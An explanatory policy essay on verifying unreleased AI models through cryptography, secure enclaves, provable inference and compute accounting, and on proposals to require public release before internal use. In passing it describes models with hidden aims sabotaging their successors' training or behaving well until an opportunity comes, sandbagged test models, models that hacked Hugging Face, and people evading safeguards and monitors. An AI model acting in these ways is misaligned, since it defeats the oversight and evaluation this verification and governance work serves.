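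*Secure multiparty computation* needs no special chip. Suppose three AI companies want to publish the total number of chips that run their internal models, but none will reveal its own number. The first has 40,000. It picks three random-looking numbers that add up to 40,000, such as 512,000, −830,000 and 358,000, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to the true total. Adding hidden numbers takes little computation, but multiplying them requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the method's overhead.

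Two of the three companies could still pool their numbers, subtract them from the total and learn the third's. Multiparty computation can't prevent this because the total itself reveals the number. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise. With only three companies, the noise needed would make the total useless, but the method works well for large groups.

Suppose 200 employees are asked whether they have seen a model hide a mistake. Each tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the others toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If a share *p* of the staff have seen it happen, the expected share of yes answers is

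*¼ + p/2*

so 40 per cent saying yes would put *p* at about 30 per cent, give or take 14 points. A yes is three times as likely from someone who has seen it as from someone who hasn't, so no single answer exposes anybody. The formal guarantee of differential privacy is a limit on that ratio.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. They hide the balls behind their back, swap them or not, and show them again. Each time, a friend who can see colours says whether the balls were swapped. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so the colour-blind person is soon convinced that the balls differ but never learns which is red. To prove that it did a calculation correctly, a computer commits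 to all the intermediate numbers and then answers random challenges about whether they fit together. It can derive the challenges from the commitment, so anyone can check the proof later without taking part.

### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about dangerous biology, and a company has an internal model whose weights it won't share. The public should learn only whether the model answered at least 60 per cent of the questions correctly on 1 March.

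First, the evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the questions and the marking rules, and the company publishes a fingerprint of the weights. Both then read the program that will run the test, looking for mistakes and for tricks, such as a line that would leak part of the model with the result. When they are satisfied, both sign it. They check by attestation that an enclave has loaded exactly this program, then send the enclave their encrypted files. The program confirms that the files match the published fingerprints, runs the questions through the model, marks the answers, signs a one-word verdict and erases everything else.

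A fingerprint published on 1 March shows that the weights existed by then. To show that the test didn't happen earlier, the program can include in the signed verdict something nobody could have known in advance, such as that morning's lottery numbers.

| Job | Tool | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Stop either side from swapping files later | Commitments | Input verification |
| Hide the questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator | Enclave, or multiparty computation | Input privacy |
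| Show that the agreed program ran | Attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof | Output verification |
| Reveal only the verdict | A one-word result, with noise or a limit on repeat tests | Output privacy |
| Prevent unapproved tests | Both signatures required for every run | Flow governance |

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave for part of the check, but the company would have to run the model itself. It would then see the questions, so the evaluator could use each one only once.

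The limit on repeat tests protects both the company and the public. If the evaluator could rerun the test with a different pass mark each time, it could work out the exact score out of 500 from nine verdicts. A model that would reach 60 per cent in nine runs out of ten has a 65 per cent chance of falling short at least once in ten runs, so a company could make its model look harmless by repeating the test and publishing only a run that fell short. A public count of every run would expose this.

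Some forms of cheating remain possible even with all five tools. A company could train the model to do badly on biology before committing to its weights. It could allow one attempt per question in the test while its own researchers get a hundred. The evaluator could write poor questions, and nobody else could object because the questions are secret.

The simplest way to cheat on such a test is to submit a weaker model. The fingerprints prove that the enclave tested the weights the company committed to, but not that anyone at the company uses those weights. If Anthropic had submitted Claude Mythos 5 in July, every signature would have been valid, but the public would have learned nothing about Model 2.

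### What the pilots have tried

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried a test of this kind with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows from a set of biology questions. Researchers wrote the test using made-up versions of both files, the two organisations approved the code, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud ran it.

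The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Enclaves slow these chips by less than 5 per cent. A bigger problem than the slowdown was that the researchers could see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would want to hide for a real internal model. Participants also found the security evidence too technical and wanted something like the padlock that web browsers show.

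The first test with real secrets came in August 2026, when the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) stress that hiding the questions keeps them from leaking into a model's training and inflating its later scores.

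That is real progress, but Flash-Lite is a small model that customers could already use. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would want somebody else to perform the attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights fill several terabytes of memory. Enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, which an AI company has in its own data centre.

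### Proving which model wrote an answer

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could stop a routing service from secretly substituting a cheaper model. They might also help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

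The company first commits to the model's weights. For each reply, it then proves that running those weights on that prompt gives that output, without revealing the weights. Anthropic tested FlashProve, its prototype of this method, on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once. After that, one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as much work as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

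Earlier systems handled models of up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per reply. At FlashProve's speed, the 500 biology questions would take one chip under 80 minutes if each fitted into 1,024 tokens and had a one-letter answer. A company could also cut costs by proving only a random sample of its replies. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to its computing bill. If 1 per cent of the replies came from a different model, 300 random proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. An outsider would have to choose the sample after the company had sent the replies.

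The prototype has gaps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices models normally make when writing, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Anthropic wrote computer-checked mathematical proofs that the protocol is sound, but warns that the running code may not match the protocol exactly.

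FlashProve also proves a statement about a close copy of the model rather than the model itself. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result, and the same model may give slightly different answers to the same prompt. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. The copy's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. A company would therefore have to use the copy for its work or accept that the proof covers a slightly different model.

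Sable proves that a given model produced a whole reply, including the random choices made during generation. A 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits only models that are already public.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, leaves the original model running as it is and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks find a fault with probability

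*1 − (1 − s)^k*

so 20 checks almost always catch a company that faked half the work, but miss one that faked 1 per cent about four times in five. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

| Project | Model | Size | Published cost | Are the weights hidden? |
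|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2 | Small | 28 minutes, mostly discussion; chip under 5% slower | Yes, but not the architecture |
| Gemini pilot, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not public | Not given in the announcements | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 72 to 94 times normal running | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal running | Not after many proofs |
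| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of chip time per proof | Yes |

The multiples for FlashProve and Sable aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running its model.

The version of o3 that OpenAI sold was different from the one that produced the puzzle scores. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the weights behind the scores and proved which weights its customers were using, anyone could have detected the change on the day the model went on sale.

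A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card for Claude Fable, which stated that a separate filter would check for people using the model to develop leading AI systems. If the filter detected this, the model's performance would quietly get worse, even though the customer would still be using Fable. A useful proof would therefore have to cover the filters, hidden instructions and limits on reasoning as well as the weights. Song's design includes some of these.

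### Linking the tested model to the one in use

Provable inference can partly address the risk that a company submits a weaker model for testing than the one it uses internally. A regulator could pick pieces of internal work at random from the company's logs, such as code written by a model, and demand proof that the tested weights produced them. The company could defeat this check by keeping its best model's work out of the logs, so someone also has to establish that the logs are complete, which cryptography can't do by itself.

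*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) suggests recording timestamped fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an inspector can later ask the company to account for it. This would make it risky for the company to send an undeclared model's answers to staff outside. The method would reveal less about a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the same data centre, because little of that work has to leave.

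Another approach is to account for all the computing power and memory in a data centre. If declared work uses all of it, there is no room for a secret model. Sensors on the power supply can roughly show what the chips are doing without exposing any data. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND has proposed surprise memory checks. An inspector would send the chips enough random data to fill their memory, then demand parts of it back too quickly for the data to have been stored elsewhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would add monitoring equipment to existing chips and keep all confidential data on site. It needs guards and physical inspections to check that the equipment is connected properly.

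These schemes are designs or early prototypes, and they cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. They would also be intrusive, so a company might accept them under a treaty or a law but has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

### Claims that don't fit into a program

These tools work best on precise claims, such as "the best internal model scored at least 60 per cent on this test" or "experts reviewed at least half of the changes to the training code". Checking the second claim depends on accurate review records, because an enclave that adds up false records will still sign the resulting total.

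Many disputes about unreleased models are harder to state. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on its assumptions. An enclave could run METR's calculation on the confidential data and prove that the arithmetic was right, which would be useful because outsiders can't check it now. It couldn't show which assumptions were best, or whether AI caused the speed-up. A program also can't prove that a risk is "low" if nobody has defined "low".

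These methods also can only answer questions that someone has thought to ask. Even if cryptography had perfectly verified Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview, the review would still have missed the reckless behaviour that employees later encountered.

Whoever chooses what to test can abuse that power. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and warn that the people who design a system may have different goals than the people it affects. A company could prove several flattering facts about an internal model and refuse all other tests. An outside body should therefore choose at least some of the tests, and the company should have to say publicly when it refuses one.

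Participants at the AViD workshop raised the possibility of using an AI model to answer broader questions about confidential material. An enclave could hold the company's logs and an auditing model, which would search the logs for anything worrying and release a short report. The model could read far more than METR's two and a half staff. But its report would be a judgement rather than a proof, and a long enough report could leak secrets. Outsiders would also need evidence that the auditing model was competent and honest, especially if the company under examination had built it.

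## Proposals to require public release before internal use

Outsiders can learn something about an unreleased model through evaluators and cryptography. Several writers would rather let the public use the model itself, and propose forbidding companies to build their next model with one they haven't released.

### From a waiting period to a release requirement

The recent debate grew out of a proposal that doesn't involve the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in AI development but outlines a law to slow it down. The law would include a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new and significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

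Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the full 60 to 90 days unless OpenAI and other rivals do too (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel endorsed the wait but added the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. The week before, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule that companies may use only released models for internal research, with no further wait after release.

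The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already published related ideas. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. In a footnote, it goes further and supports releasing models before using them for internal research, at least if they can automate nearly all of that research. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier should do AI research.

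The table shows how each rule would apply to Claude Mythos Preview, assuming that training ended on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version, and that Claude Fable 5 counts as the public release, as Patel suggests.

| Version | Wait before the model may help build its successor | Must the public have it? | Earliest date for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | 14 days after training | No | 10 March |
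| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days after training | No | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton | Until release | Yes | 9 June |
| Patel | 90 days after release | Yes | 7 September |
| Lifland and colleagues | About nine months after training | No | Late November |

Anthropic would presumably have released Fable sooner if its research had depended on it, so the two dates based on release probably overstate the delay. Still, the company had built Model 2 by 15 July, and Patel's rule might well have kept it from using Mythos Preview in that work.

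None of these rules would stop progress, because a company could keep working with the best model it was allowed to use. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work, so they don't independently confirm each other.

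Brinton accepts that a release requirement wouldn't slow progress enough by itself. The case for adding it to a waiting period therefore depends mostly on what the public gains from having the model.

### Patel's argument

Patel's argument has roughly this structure:

1. A model that is too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor.
2. The safety problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.
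3. Companies will have less and less reason to release their best models.
4. So the law should make a company release a model before using it to build the next one.

If a model unfit for release is also unfit to build its successor, the company shouldn't use it for either purpose, but it doesn't follow that the company must release a model that is fit for both. To support that requirement, Patel cites the benefits he expects from release: researchers could fix alignment problems as they appear, the public and governments would recognize what AI can do, power would be less concentrated in the leading company, and companies would race less.

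Patel's comparison of the dangers of internal use and public release is convincing for a model that might have aims of its own. Such a model could sabotage its successor's training, and the successor would be harder to stop. He likens keeping the model inside the company to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it's too dangerous for the park. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that by the time a company considers releasing a model that could seize control, the model that built it has largely determined the new model's aims. Employees who fear that their best models are too hard to control to release have at least as much reason to worry about the work those models do inside the company.

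The comparison is much weaker for misuse. It would be reckless to sell a model that has no aims of its own and does whatever anyone asks, since one customer in a million might want a bioweapon. Letting a few hundred vetted researchers use it to write training code would be far less dangerous, although one of them might abuse it or help someone steal it.

Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch someone making a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch rogue agents inside the data centre. The two tasks overlap a lot, but each involves problems the other doesn't. A filter for customers mostly looks for dangerous requests, while a monitor for internal research has to spot subtle sabotage in code that looks normal. A company could therefore be good at one and bad at the other.

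Companies don't necessarily hold internal use to a stricter standard than public release. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This supports Patel's suspicion that companies accept more risk in private. It also exposes a gap in his rule, because a company could release a model with strong safeguards, wait 90 days, and then run it internally without them.

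Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness as evidence about incentives. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. Patel adds that if each release threatened another group of workers' jobs, companies might start to fear the political reaction more than they wanted the sales.

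Customers still account for the other two thirds of Claude's use, and their money helps pay for the chips. Anthropic's recent behaviour only partly fits Patel's prediction. The Straits Times reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Patel would expect. But it has also postponed the full internal use of one model and delayed pretraining of the next by at least six weeks, which a company racing ahead in secret wouldn't do.

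### Misuse and hurried safeguards

Anyone can misuse a released model. In a report published on 10 September, Anthropic said that people had repeatedly got around its safeguards to attempt, and often carry out, harmful activities, including cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development (recounted in Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

Patel replies that a company may take the time it needs to build filters and monitors, and the 90 days start only when the model goes on sale. If the company can't make the model safe enough to sell, it can't use the model for research either. This position is consistent, but if no filter ever proves good enough against bioweapons, the rule becomes a ban on building anything with models above a certain level. Some supporters would welcome that. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, would prefer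 to stop frontier progress altogether and sees Patel's amendment as an improvement on Amodei's plan.

*Beware delaying public deployment* judges the risk of catastrophic misuse of models like Mythos Preview to be quite low. For more dangerous models, it argues that delaying release probably helps in the short term, has unclear effects over one to five years, and is likely to do harm after that because society would have had less practice with the technology. Biology is a harder case than computer security because attackers probably have a bigger advantage there. Considering these periods separately seems sensible, but the long-term prediction is largely a guess, and a single successful biological attack could outweigh the benefits of years of practice.

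The rule would also encourage companies to rush their safety work. At present a company can spend another month testing its filters while its own research continues. Under Patel's rule, that month would delay the research, so managers would be tempted to declare the filters ready too soon. Giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, would also delay the company's research. An outside body would therefore have to decide when a model was fit for release. Amodei's proposed law would require outside testing and let the government block both releases and internal use.

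One benefit of requiring public release first is that it would broaden the effect of existing laws. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that can delay a public release without affecting internal use. If internal research had to wait for release, a safety check that delayed the release would also delay the research.

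### Rivals and foreign states

Competitors could use a released model to catch up. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill imagines a company that uses a rival's GPT-8 to train GPT-9, having spent far less on research. Competitors could also train their own models on the released model's answers, which researchers call distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that helping other developers is plausibly the biggest downside of release.

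A foreign company not subject to the law would benefit most, because it could start using an American model for research on the day of release, while the company that built the model would have to wait 90 days. Patel responds that it might be sensible for released models to refuse to do frontier AI research. Anthropic has already tried something similar with Fable's filter.

Having released models refuse to do AI research would help, but people would try to get around the refusals as they do other safeguards, and much AI research is hard to tell apart from ordinary programming. Others could also still distill a model from its answers to other questions. Refusals would also hide the ability that the rule is about, because outsiders trying to learn how close a model was to building its successor would find that it declined to try. A company could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers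 a version that doesn't refuse.

A country that adopted such a rule alone might lose its lead in AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. Parrack also considers the possibility that China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't, or that export controls might fail. If five American companies split the US total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as China had in its pool.

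Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, which would have weaker models to copy or steal. This argument supports a waiting period much better than a release requirement, because foreign developers can start distilling a model as soon as it is on sale but would have to steal one that stays inside the company for 90 days.

### What counts as release

A company could meet the requirement by releasing a weak version of its model. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable was on sale, so he allows some difference between the public and internal models. Fable's limits on computer security work are for safety, but a company could also limit how long the public model reasons, charge so much that few people try it, or allow each customer only a few questions a day. OpenAI sold a different o3 from the one it had previewed, even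 though no law gave it a reason to.

A workable rule would need to require that the public and internal versions of a model use the same underlying weights, that the company publish every other difference between them, and that customers be able to buy a minimum amount of computing power. Provable inference might eventually let customers check the weights. The law would also have to define when a retrained model becomes a new one. If every weekly update started another 90-day period, companies would always be behind on the paperwork. If no update did, a company could release a model once and then improve its private copy indefinitely. Under Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities," a regulator would have to decide which updates count.

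Someone would have to check that the company wasn't secretly breaking the rule. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this requires monitoring the company's computing power, because it could run the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* a database in which companies record every job. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat. At a company with a million chips, that could still be 60,000, enough for a great deal of research.

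### What outsiders would learn

Customers could test what the model does well, how easily people can trick it, and whether it makes things up or hides mistakes, on far more kinds of work than any evaluator could arrange. They can also find weaknesses quickly, as Amazon did when it got around Fable's safeguards. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that if companies developed models faster but kept releasing them at the old rate, each release would bring a bigger jump. A release requirement would make it harder for a company to get several steps ahead in private.

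Even if companies had to release a model before using it internally, the public still wouldn't know how many copies the company runs, what permissions those copies have, or whether anyone reviews the code they write. The public also wouldn't see problems in the training of the next model. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Customers chatting with a finished model would have been very unlikely to discover the board.

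Patel also seems to think that 90 days without trouble would be good evidence that a model can safely help build its successor. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, doubts this, with good reason. If the public version of a model refuses to do AI research, releasing it doesn't test how the model behaves when doing that research. A model with hidden aims might also behave well for customers and wait for a better opportunity. Without the settled methods that Cotra finds lacking, nobody could say how much 90 days without trouble should reassure us, though trouble in that period would be much more informative. The rule would therefore supplement internal evaluation but couldn't replace it.

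### What would favour or sink the rule

The rule would look better if the gap between internal and public models widened at several companies that kept using the internal ones for research, and unnecessary if competition kept the gap to a couple of months. Researchers could use past models to check whether public use finds important problems, by establishing when the company first knew about each serious fault in a released model and when a customer first reported it. Patel's case would be much stronger if customers often found faults within 90 days that staff had missed, and those faults also affected internal work.

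Comparing other developers' progress while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview with their progress after Fable went on sale might show how much release helps rivals. If they improved just as quickly in the first period, withholding the model did little to protect Anthropic's lead. The comparison would be rough, because rivals were also improving their own methods. Clear evidence that a foreign developer had caught up by distilling a released model would greatly weaken the case for the rule, as would routine success in getting around refusals to do AI research. A mass-casualty attack that depended on a public model would probably defeat the proposal.

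Anthropic could try the proposal on a small scale, using the 14-day wait it has already promised. Once its next model was fit for release, it could start selling the model at the beginning of the wait, then publish a list of the faults that customers found before its own staff did.
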